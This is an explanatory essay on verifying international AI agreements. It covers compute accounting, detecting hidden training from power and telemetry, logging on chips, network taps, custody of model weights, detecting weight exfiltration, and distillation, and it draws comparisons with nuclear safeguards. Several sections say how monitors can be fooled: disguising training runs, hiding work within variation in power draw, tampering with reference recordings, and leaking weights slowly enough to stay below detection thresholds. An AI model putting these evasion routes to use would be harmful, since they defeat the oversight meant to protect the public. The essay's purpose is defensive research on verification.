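A declared training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the chips in the example takes 6.9 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization and 5.6 million at 50 percent. If the verifier assumes 40 percent and the developer secretly achieves 50, the verifier wrongly attributes 1.4 million chip-hours to the declared run. The developer could use them for another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

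A scale at a plutonium plant has the same error whether or not the operator is stealing, so inspectors can estimate that error from past measurements. But an AI developer partly controls its own utilization, and one that wants to cheat has a reason to improve its software and hide the improvement. Data from honest developers would show their usual efficiency, which may be well below what a cheater could achieve. A standard deviation calculated from those data would therefore give inspectors false confidence.

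Baker and colleagues instead use a conservative bound, in which the verifier assumes the highest utilization anyone could plausibly achieve, so that a developer cannot gain hidden computing by exceeding it. This bound produces false alarms. If the developer in the example honestly runs every chip at 40 percent all month and the verifier assumes 50, the declared work accounts for only 57.6 million of the 72 million chip-hours. The other 14.4 million would look like a violation larger than the 11.8 million in the example. An honest service running at 5 percent could account for only a tenth of its chip-hours.

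The verifier could reduce these false alarms by assuming the best utilization achievable in practice rather than a theoretical maximum. It could also help developers reach that level, perhaps for a fee, since greater efficiency would lower their power bills. This could be politically difficult because it would transfer technology between rivals, but Baker and colleagues note that a developer already at 50 percent utilization could at most double its efficiency.

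Some gaps will remain ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then checking the suspicious site more intensively, and then letting inspectors see more of the developer's data or code. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Partial penalties could deter a developer from committing several small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish fully.

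### Inferring operations from power

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier could also estimate the total number of operations from a power meter:

total operations = sum over time of (power × operations per joule)

It would compare this total with the operations that the declared work explains:

operations explained = declared model operations × (hardware operations / model operations)

Hardware operations include any calculation that the chip repeats. During training, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. A run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, according to Scher and Thiergart. If the verifier conservatively assumed a ratio of 1 between hardware operations and declared operations, an honest developer would be unable to explain 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Banning repeated calculations would solve this but make training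 substantially less efficient. The problem does not normally arise when people use a finished model, so the method suits that kind of work better.

The main difficulty is that the energy needed for one operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. It ranged from 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers chosen to use a lot of energy.

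Even if the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic, each operation may use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The verifier has to accept the higher figure to avoid accusing an honest operator. An operator whose declared work uses only 1.10 picojoules per operation then has 1.09 picojoules per operation left for undeclared work. A hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the operator could hide about two of them for each declared operation. Variation in idle power could also hide some work, because idle chips drew between 63 and 96 watts depending on what they had been doing.

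The chip's speed is the other constraint on hidden work. An A100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit. If the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, the remaining 58 percent of the time is enough for hidden 8-bit operations equal to 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. In that case, the power meter rules out none of these operations. This is an upper limit, since a real operator might not be able to combine all the most efficient options. But Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity in a test where the honest and cheating runs used the same total energy.

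The limit falls to 5.9 percent for a verifier that reruns the declared work to measure its energy use and knows the chip's clock speed. This verifier also assumes that the chip had not been sitting cold and that hidden work resembled the calculations of a real language model, which use at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. No deployable method can yet read the clock speed independently of the operator. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves a limit of about 100 percent.

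The study tested individual A100s and did not extend its limit to whole data centers. If 5.9 percent applied to each of the 100,000 chips in the example, an operator could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations a month, almost as many as with the assumed 5 percent error. A power meter could therefore support other evidence but would be a poor basis for a balance.

### Matching a workload's signature

The third method compares the pattern of a chip's activity over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce:

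chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected signature of a verified workload

A signature might be the rise and fall of a chip's power use or data traffic. The verifier can learn the signature by running the declared work on similar hardware that it trusts. It then doesn't need to know utilization, because an honest job matches its signature even if it is inefficient. The main difficulty is that a developer might imitate the signature. Baker and colleagues warn that someone might compress a declared job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern, which would free the remaining chip-hours for hidden work.

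Recent experiments suggest that training is fairly easy to recognize when nobody disguises it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training stands out mainly because updating the model's weights causes a brief dip in power.

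They then tried four ways of disguising training. The hardest to detect mixed inference with training that changed only a small set of added weights. A classifier not trained on this disguise caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, but adding a rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings taken from the chips once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, the method identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, though this fell to between 43 and 87 percent when training was disguised in the ways hardest to detect. It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. If all 100,000 chips in the example were running only finished models, one round of checks would flag about 3,000 of them. The readings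 can be trusted only if the hardware prevents the operator from altering them.

Compute accounting needs a more specific test that checks whether a chip is doing what its owner declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) came closest to such a test by training a monitor to recognize only the declared inference and idle time on one H200. In a day of recordings, the monitor detected all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A single alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate the example's 72 million chip-hours would produce about 8 million false alarms a month. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of chips that trigger them repeatedly, since a large training run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

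The monitor depends on untampered reference recordings, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all hidden training of one type, with no increase in false alarms to reveal the problem. Tests with openly run training did not reveal it either, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of that training. An operator who can cheat while the verifier is recording can therefore keep cheating undetected.

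*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a case in which a verifier has access only to a building's power supply. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. In the simulations, with a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

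The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 percent of the runs disguised this way. Small training experiments suggested that the disguise would require 93 to 267 percent more computing. The simulation did not include batteries large enough to smooth the building's power use, or training without synchronized cycles.

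In all these experiments, the operator hid training among other kinds of work. An operator with permission for one large training run could instead hide a prohibited run among permitted training. A general test for training would not reveal it, so the verifier would need signatures specific enough to tell one training run from another.

### Checking that the declared work happened

A balance can also fail because the declaration is false. Suppose a developer claims to serve customers with a large model but secretly uses one that needs half as many operations. The declaration would account for twice as much computing as the service used, and the developer could use the difference for hidden training. This resembles a plutonium drum that contains less than its label shows.

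A verifier can check declared work by re-execution, which means running randomly chosen parts of it again to see whether they give the same results. The developer has to keep the data needed to do this. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage records would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running the model, though customers may object to having their data kept.

Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different answers. AI chips often change the order to save time. If the verifier tolerates small differences, a dishonest developer has some room to hide deliberate ones.

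Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a computation can be repeated exactly if the developer records the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes during normal service. Cankaya demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using software not yet optimized for speed.

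Cryptographic proofs could eventually show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but they are still slow. Cankaya cites one system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. That may be fast enough for random checks but not for checking every computation.

### Sampling the logs of individual chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to verify training runs without drawing up a balance. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the chip at random moments and save a copy of the model weights in its memory. It would also store a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips, and the owner would have to produce records of a training run that leads to the saved weights. The verifier would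 rerun parts of that training on a neutral computer to check the records.

One chip with weights from a prohibited run would be enough to prove a violation. This is the same logic as looking for emptied drums in a plutonium store. If H is the size of the run in FLOP, a the FLOP one chip can perform per day, T the length of the run in days and C the total number of chips, then the share of chips involved is:

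q = H / (aTC)

The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of m days is:

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q(1 − e^(−fm)))] × m/T

Here p is the desired chance of detection, and f is the average number of copies each chip saves per day. The expression 1 − e^(−fm) is the chance that a chip saves at least one copy during the period. Shavit sets p at 90 percent, f at 0.1 and both m and T at 30 days, so about 95 percent of the chips in a prohibited run would contain evidence. The method also assumes that the verifier knows about every chip, that inspectors can recognize tampering, and that the prohibited run uses its chips at full speed.

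Shavit's table gives the number of inspections a year for different stocks of H100s. The last two rows are projections for larger models trained in the same way as Chinchilla, a 2022 model.

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10²³ | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
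| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion weights (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion weights (projected) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

When a run uses only a small share of the chips, the formula simplifies to:

inspections a year ≈ 885 × (daily output of all chips / size of the run)

If the world has about 20 million AI chips, as estimated in July 2026, and each is treated as an H100, together they can perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 3,860 of these chips for 30 days, or one in every 5,200. Inspectors would have to examine about 12,600 chips a month, or 153,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

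| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 20 million chips | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,530,000 | 1,530 |
| 10²⁵ | 153,000 | 153 |
| 10²⁶ | 15,300 | 15 |
| 3.5 × 10²⁶ (100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilization) | 4,400 | 4 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,500 | 2 |

The IAEA had about 280 active inspectors in 2021. An organization of that size could look for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, but looking for runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require more than five times as many people. The world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If both trends continued, the number of inspections needed to protect against the same capability would rise almost eightfold each year.

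Utilization matters less here than in a balance, and assuming full utilization overstates the number of inspections needed. A violator whose chips ran at 40 percent would need two and a half times as many of them, so about 61,000 inspections would be enough to detect a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Another simplification understates the number. Weights saved before a run passes H do not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, so Shavit's calculation applies to runs that continue to 2H. To catch runs by the time they reached 10²⁵ FLOP, a verifier would have to set H at half that, which doubles the inspections to about 306,000.

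Changing a training run's schedule would hardly help a violator. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance that inspectors pick one of them in any given month, but it also gives inspectors more months in which to do so. Shavit calculates that this reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time does not reduce it at all.

The harder problems concern the chips. Some AI chips lack the security features that logging requires, and Shavit acknowledged that adding them to chips already sold might be impossible. AI chips also run other programs, such as climate models, and firmware cannot easily identify which jobs it should log. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, but a violator could then use those chips for a prohibited training run.

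### Recording network traffic

Cankaya proposes monitoring the network instead, so that the verifier does not have to trust the chips. The AI servers would sit inside a guarded perimeter, and network taps would copy all traffic crossing its main connections. The taps would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, and the data center's owner would keep the data.

Later, the verifier would pick some of the hashes at random. The owner would have to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data center, which would rerun the work. Each side would provide at least one of these computers, and a third party would provide another. The computers would release a result only if their outputs all matched. The check would fail if any data were missing or did not match its hash.

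As with a chip registry, 3,000 random checks that find no false records give 95 percent confidence that less than 0.1 percent of the records are false. In the 100,000-chip example, 0.1 percent of the capacity is 72,000 chip-hours, or about 10²³ FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP that hidden work would have to reach to be detected with a 5 percent error in the balance. The comparison holds only if the verifier chooses records in proportion to the computing they represent. Otherwise, one false record could conceal a very large job.

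Checking records also cannot reveal unrecorded work. A hidden training run could stay inside the perimeter, especially if the perimeter surrounds a whole training cluster. Cankaya would therefore draw the perimeter around only a few hundred chips for inference. Training would need either a much larger perimeter or taps on the extremely fast connections between chips.

Cankaya suggests two further checks for hidden work. The verifier could fill a server's unused memory with random data, leaving no room for another program, and then test whether the data is still there. It could also compare the recorded work with how much the hardware should have been able to do in the same time. The second check is a form of compute accounting, so its accuracy would again depend on how well the verifier can predict the chips' performance.

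Innocent hardware or software faults would cause some checks to fail, much as clerical mistakes would in a chip registry. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate failed checks, since a cheater could blame a malfunction and an honest owner could be falsely accused.

The proposal is a working draft, and its central parts still need testing. Cankaya does not yet know exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data center, which affects the cost of the taps. Engineers at Amodo Design, a company that develops verification hardware, are still investigating whether simple optical splitters can copy the signals on the fastest connections.

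## Accounting for model weights

Model weights are stored in a file that an inspector can examine at any time, whereas computing leaves nothing behind to recount. The file has an exact size, and its hash shows whether anyone has altered it, so checking it involves no measurement error. In these respects weights are easier to account for than plutonium. But a thief can copy the weights and leave the original file unchanged, so checking that file would not reveal the theft.

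Suppose a developer starts the year with 12 authorized copies of a model, makes 5 more and deletes 3. It should have 14. In June, an intruder copies one of the files to a computer outside the company. In December, inspectors find 14 copies, each with the right hash:

missing copies = 12 + 5 − 3 − 14 = 0

They would have found exactly the same without the theft. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

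1. A balance reveals a theft only if the theft leaves less in place than the books say should be there.
2. Copying a file leaves the original in place and unchanged.
3. Therefore a balance comes out the same whether or not someone has copied the weights.

Copying model weights removes nothing, so the missing amount M in the detection formula for plutonium, Φ(M/σ − 1.645), is zero. The chance of an alarm is then 5 percent, the same as if nothing had been copied, and reducing the measurement error σ cannot raise it.

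Shavit's proposal would have inspectors check saved weights for evidence of prohibited training. Shavit accepted that once someone has trained a prohibited model, its weights may "be copied undetectably", and people can run the copies on consumer processors that the proposal leaves unmonitored.

### Numbered copies, keys and sealed enclosures

A material balance detects diversion by showing that material is missing, but copying model weights leaves the original in place. Attempts to adapt accountancy to weights therefore have to make copying leave a trace or make the copy useless.

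If a developer numbered its copies of the weights, as manufacturers number chips, a duplicate made by a thief would carry the same number as the original. Inspectors who saw two chips with the same number would detect a fraud, but a thief has no reason to present a stolen file for inspection. Numbering helps only if the stolen copy turns up later, when its number could be used to identify the site it was taken from.

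A better reply is that the developer can encrypt the weights, so that a copy of the file is useless without the key. But the key is also data, typically 32 bytes, and can be copied just as the weights can unless it is kept in hardware that uses it but never releases it. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, a set of security features built into its chips, is a step in this direction. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. The chip also has to decrypt the weights to use them.

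A sealed enclosure would protect the whole server, for example by destroying the chips if it detected tampering. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems.

If such hardware worked, it would restore a form of item accountancy, because every usable copy would be inside a physical device that can't be duplicated like a file. Inspectors would count the devices and check that nobody had opened them. But the accounting would have to be far stricter than it is for plutonium. In the store of 500 drums, a diverter needed the contents of eight to make a bomb, and checking 157 drums gave a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty. A thief needs to open only one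 enclosure, because one readable copy can produce any number of others. With 1,000 enclosures, inspectors would have to check 950 for the same chance of finding the opened one. By then the weights would have been taken, and nobody could be sure of recovering every copy, whereas it is possible to be sure that all of the stolen plutonium has been recovered.

### A register of copies and keys

A verifier can still keep a register of the hash, location and custodian of each authorized copy. The parties can exchange hashes without revealing the weights. Comparing hashes would let a verifier confirm that the model a developer submitted for safety tests is the one it runs for customers. Scher and Thiergart identify confirming this as one of the main difficulties in testing another country's models.

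The register would be hard to keep because operators load fresh copies into memory whenever they start servers. If one running copy occupies 32 chips, a data center with 100,000 chips can hold about 3,100 copies. Anthropic's models also run on other companies' hardware. An appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft alongside its own. According to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post, the weights go to many of those companies' data centers. A practical register would therefore list the stored files and the sites allowed to load them, rather than every copy in memory.

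A hash identifies only an exact copy, so each update to the model needs a new entry. A developer can show that it still has a file, but it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy.

Encryption keys are fewer and easier to guard than copies of model weights. Governments have long kept accounts of secret cryptographic material. In the US system, a custodian signs for each numbered item, takes regular inventories and records its destruction before a witness, and the most sensitive keys require two people to be present. These rules make individuals answerable for what they hold, but they do not detect copying. From the late 1960s until 1985, a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold copies of key material to the Soviet Union. Inventories did not reveal the copying because the originals were still there. The FBI caught Walker after a tip from his former wife.

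Modern hardware allows a stricter kind of account, because a device that guards a key can record every use of it:

unexplained loads = recorded uses of the key − declared loads of the model

If the device decrypted the weights 3,112 times in a month and the operator can account for 3,100 server starts, someone has to explain the other 12 decryptions. The balance counts decryptions instead of files because a theft would add to the number of decryptions. It works only if the device's records are accurate and nobody can read the weights from a server that loaded them legitimately.

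### Measuring what leaves the data center

A thief who copies weights over a network has to send them out of the building, and a large model takes a long time to send. A verifier can therefore draw up a balance for the boundary:

unexplained data = data that left − data explained by declared outputs

days to leak = size of the model / unexplained data per day

A service that runs a 1-terabyte (TB) model and sends customers 1 TB of data a day could send out the whole model in one day if nobody checked its traffic. If declared outputs explain all but 0.5 percent of that traffic, at most 5 gigabytes (GB) a day could be model weights, and sending out all 1,000 GB would take at least 200 days.

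| Size of model | Data sent per day | Share unexplained | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 100% | 1 day |
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 0.5% | 200 days |
| 1 TB | 10 TB | 0.5% | 20 days |
| 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5% | 400 days |
| 250 GB | 1 TB | 0.5% | 50 days |

The last row matters because developers can often compress a model to about a quarter of its size with a modest loss of quality, and a thief might settle for that version.

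The 0.5 percent is the most that could leave unnoticed, and is not evidence that any has left. Accountancy at a large plutonium plant sets a similar limit. Here the size of the model serves as the significant quantity, and unlike most such figures, it comes directly from the thing being safeguarded.

The example and the 0.5 percent come from Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They assume that an attacker controls the server that runs the model and can alter its answers. A separate computer logs every request and answer, and an isolated verification server reruns a random selection of the requests on a trusted copy of the model.

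The check relies on being able to largely reproduce a language model's output. At each step, the model picks a token, which is a word or part of a word, partly at random. A starting number called a seed determines the randomness, so the same model with the same seed should pick the same tokens. Rounding differences between computers change the token at about 2 percent of positions. The verifier therefore estimates which tokens an honest server could have produced at each position. A position with only one possible token can carry no hidden information, one with two can carry at most one bit, and one with eight can carry at most three bits. Adding up these limits gives the maximum amount of information an attacker could leak through the answer by any method.

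Checking a message takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier can process the finished text in one pass. The verifier also needs to check only a sample. At 2 kilobytes a message, 1 TB a day is 500 million messages. If 1 percent of them were altered, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 1,000 altered messages.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 500 prompts each. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, it cut the possible leak to less than 0.5 percent, which would slow a thief at least 200-fold. The paper puts the false positive rate below 1 percent in the abstract and at 0.01 percent in the introduction. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the design of the test suggests, an honest answer of 500 tokens would trigger a false alarm 99 percent of the time at a rate of 1 percent, and 5 percent of the time at a rate of 0.01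 percent. Even 5 percent would be far too many for a service that sends millions of answers to investigate.

### Pooling the evidence

Rinberg and colleagues (2025) left open how a security team should combine suspicious tokens from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses that problem. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers. The 2026 paper first tests a rule that raises an alarm at the first token the 2025 classifier rates as dangerous. On four models, this rule raised a false alarm in at least 98 percent of honest series of 250 answers. It also missed every series from a simulated attacker who did not know the seed. The 2025 paper had not proposed using this rule to combine evidence.

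Their replacement keeps a running score, much like the sequential tests for plutonium. It starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

The variable A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a specified size, and 0 otherwise. The monitor uses a trusted sample to estimate q, the highest plausible rate of such mismatches in honest answers. It uses only earlier answers to set λ, which determines how much each answer changes the score. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and its absence halves it. If a tenth of honest answers contain a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average.

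A score like this has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. The sample may also have given too low a value of q, which adds at most 0.5 percent to the risk, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent. The monthly plutonium tests had no such guarantee, because each additional test raised the chance of a false alarm. But the guarantee no longer holds if the model, its software or the mix of customers' requests changes, and the operator then has to recalibrate, as with a scale.

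The new monitor detected the attacker who didn't know the seed in all 1,000 simulated series on each model, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. When the attacker knew the seed and leaked slowly, the monitor always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers on one model. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token, the fastest rate tested on that model.

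If a token takes up about four bytes of text, a missed leak of 0.030 bits per token is roughly 0.1 percent of the traffic. At that rate, a 1 TB model would take about 1,050 days to leave a service sending 1 TB a day. Its owner would probably have replaced it several times by then, so missed leaks matter little for whole models. But a 32-byte key would leave in about 8,400 tokens, fewer than 20 answers of 500 tokens, so a balance of outbound data cannot protect small secrets such as the keys on which the rest of the system may depend.

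Rinberg and colleagues classify leaks by speed, much as nuclear safeguards distinguish abrupt from protracted diversion. In a fast leak, ten thousand compromised servers could each send a small part of the model before anyone had time to react. A leak over days or weeks gives security staff a chance to intervene, and one over months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. Under their method, a thief who wants to escape detection has to leak the weights more slowly.

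### Who is being checked

All these results assume that the model's owner wants to prevent the leak. The verification server and the logs must be trustworthy, the attacker must not be able to predict which answers the verifier will rerun, and the weights must have no way out except the customer-facing connection. A company protecting itself from hackers can try to meet these conditions, but under a treaty the owner may be the suspect. A government that wants to run its own model at a secret site controls the logs and can have someone carry the weights out on a portable drive, which a network meter would not detect.

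The verifier would then need its own sealed equipment on every connection, and searches at the doors. It would also need access to a copy of the model to rerun answers, which means protecting another copy. That copy would have to stay inside the owner's data center, on the isolated computers that Cankaya proposed for checking declared work, which would use hardware from both sides.

Anthropic has published more than most about protecting its own weights. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced preliminary limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, stealing them would create unusual traffic that security systems could block. The company aimed eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very difficult for a thief to finish before being detected. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot calculate a time to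 leak. Its February 2026 report added that the weights total several terabytes and that a second employee has to approve access to them.

Anthropic has since begun to check outputs as well. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, it reported a prototype that runs on live customer traffic and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. The company also attaches digital signatures to all internal token traffic, and by the time of the update these had revealed one rare, harmless fault. It has not published error rates for either method.

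According to the February report, these protections are not meant to stop state attackers or sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, states that the August report kept this exclusion and added that no leading AI developer could yet defend against such attackers. An agreement between the United States and China would have to consider these attackers.

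### Security levels

The usual scale for such claims comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report defines five levels of security, each by the kind of attacker it could probably stop. It also identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
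|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

Rinberg and colleagues intend their method mainly to help a developer move from SL3 to SL4. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project with more than 50 participants that is drafting a standard for SL5.

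A security level describes how hard it would be to steal the weights, but a verifier can't use it to determine whether a theft has happened. It is therefore comparable to the physical protection of a plutonium store, such as walls and guards, rather than to the plutonium accounts. The levels also cover only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends them to the methods developers use to build better models, and finds 44 ways to steal those methods. The methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and people can pass some of them on in a short conversation, so a register cannot account for them by listing a file.

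### Distillation and open release

A developer can also copy a model's capability through distillation, which means training a weaker model on its answers. Because every answer is a genuine output, the verification server would rerun it and find nothing wrong, and the unexplained data would be zero.

Distillation attacks can involve little data. Anthropic's August report, as ai.rud.is summarizes it, counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and measurably improves another model at coding, hacking or biology. Even at 100 KB each, 10,000 transcripts total 1 GB, which is a thousandth of the size of the 1 TB model and a thousandth of one day's traffic.

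Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese developers. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic competes with these developers, but it is also the one with the traffic records. It says its models' safeguards do not carry over to models trained this way. A distilled model is only a partial copy, but the abilities it acquires may include the dangerous ones that an agreement was meant to contain.

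Keeping a separate record for each customer would help only a little. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. An ordinary business might also send the daily average of about 860 per account. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that many accounts belong to one organization. Separate customer records also wouldn't show who obtains the transcripts later. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought some of its transcripts from vendors who had collected them from other people's use.

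Verifiers cannot check custody of openly released weights, because anyone may download them and the developer cannot recall them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warned in February 2026 that distillation can lead to the same result if the developer of the distilled model publishes it. For open weights, a register could record only the release date and the hash. Openness does make it easier to rerun declared work, because a verifier can hold its own copy of a public model and run it without handling anyone's secrets.

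### What a treaty could ask for

An agreement could still limit where the weights of the most capable closed models may be stored. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data center and monitoring the center closely. The parties would declare the permitted sites, register the hashes, and let inspectors examine the hardware that protects the keys. They could also require a minimum security level at each site and notice before anyone released a covered model openly.

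For outbound data, the treaty could set a minimum time for leaking a model's weights and let the developer choose how to meet it. If leaking a 1 TB model must take at least a year, no more than 2.7 GB of traffic a day may go unexplained. A developer that can use its checks to explain all but 0.5 percent of a site's outbound traffic could send up to about 550 GB a day from that site. It would have to explain a larger share to send more. The daily limit would need to be lowered if better compression made a smaller file worth stealing.

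The parties could also promise to report thefts. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that US law should treat unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. An equivalent duty between governments would depend on the victim noticing the theft and being willing to admit it. But a prompt report would warn the other parties that the model might already be running on undeclared chips.

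## Undeclared sites and the combining of evidence

Chip counts, computing balances and registers of model weights all start from what a state has declared. Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that the accounts at declared sites can balance even when a state has left other sites off its list, and the same could happen with an undeclared data center.

### Iraq and the reforms that followed

For years before 1991, IAEA inspectors checked the fuel of Iraq's research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none missing. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave them the right to search the whole country, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. The accounts of the declared fuel were correct but did not reveal this programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. Satellite photographs and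 information from a defector helped inspectors find the enrichment equipment.

The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993 and called it Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to produce proposals within two years. Some of its measures needed no new legal powers. For example, inspectors could wipe surfaces at declared sites with cloths and analyze the dust, since a few particles of plutonium or enriched uranium can reveal what a plant has processed even if its records are wrong. Samples taken this way in North Korea had already indicated in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The United States also gave the agency satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites there. The agency asked to inspect the sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused.

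Other measures required states' consent, given by signing an additional protocol based on the agency's 1997 model. A state that signs must describe activities that involve no nuclear material and so never appear in a material balance, such as making centrifuge parts or researching enrichment. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit to check these descriptions, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site.

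In the 2000s the agency developed the state-level concept, under which it evaluates a country as a whole instead of plant by plant. Analysts work out how the country could obtain material for a bomb, including through secret plants, and concentrate inspections on the most plausible routes. This helps determine how much effort goes into checking each plant's accounts. Russia and some other states objected that the concept could make inspections depend on subjective judgments and on intelligence from rival governments.

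### Data centers and chips that nobody declared

A verifier of an AI agreement would face the same gap without dust samples. Chips draw power and give off heat while they run, but a finished computation leaves no particles to collect. A state could build a data center in secret or hold back chips that it bought before the agreement. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 make up about a third of the country's total computing power. A Chinese declaration could therefore match every legal sale and the output of every domestic factory and still omit about that share.

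A violator could spread hidden chips across many sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers could use new training methods to combine hardware at many sites and escape rules written for large data centers. With their servers and cooling, 10,000 H100s draw roughly 15 megawatts. Divided among 20 buildings, they would draw about 0.75 megawatts per building, about as much as a large office building. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make the pessimistic assumption that splitting up a training run will reduce efficiency only slightly, so their proposals cover small data centers as well as large ones.

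Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier should track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers, because few factories make advanced chips and a data center can be almost anywhere. Tracking is the better starting point for new chips, but it does not reveal where all the old ones went.

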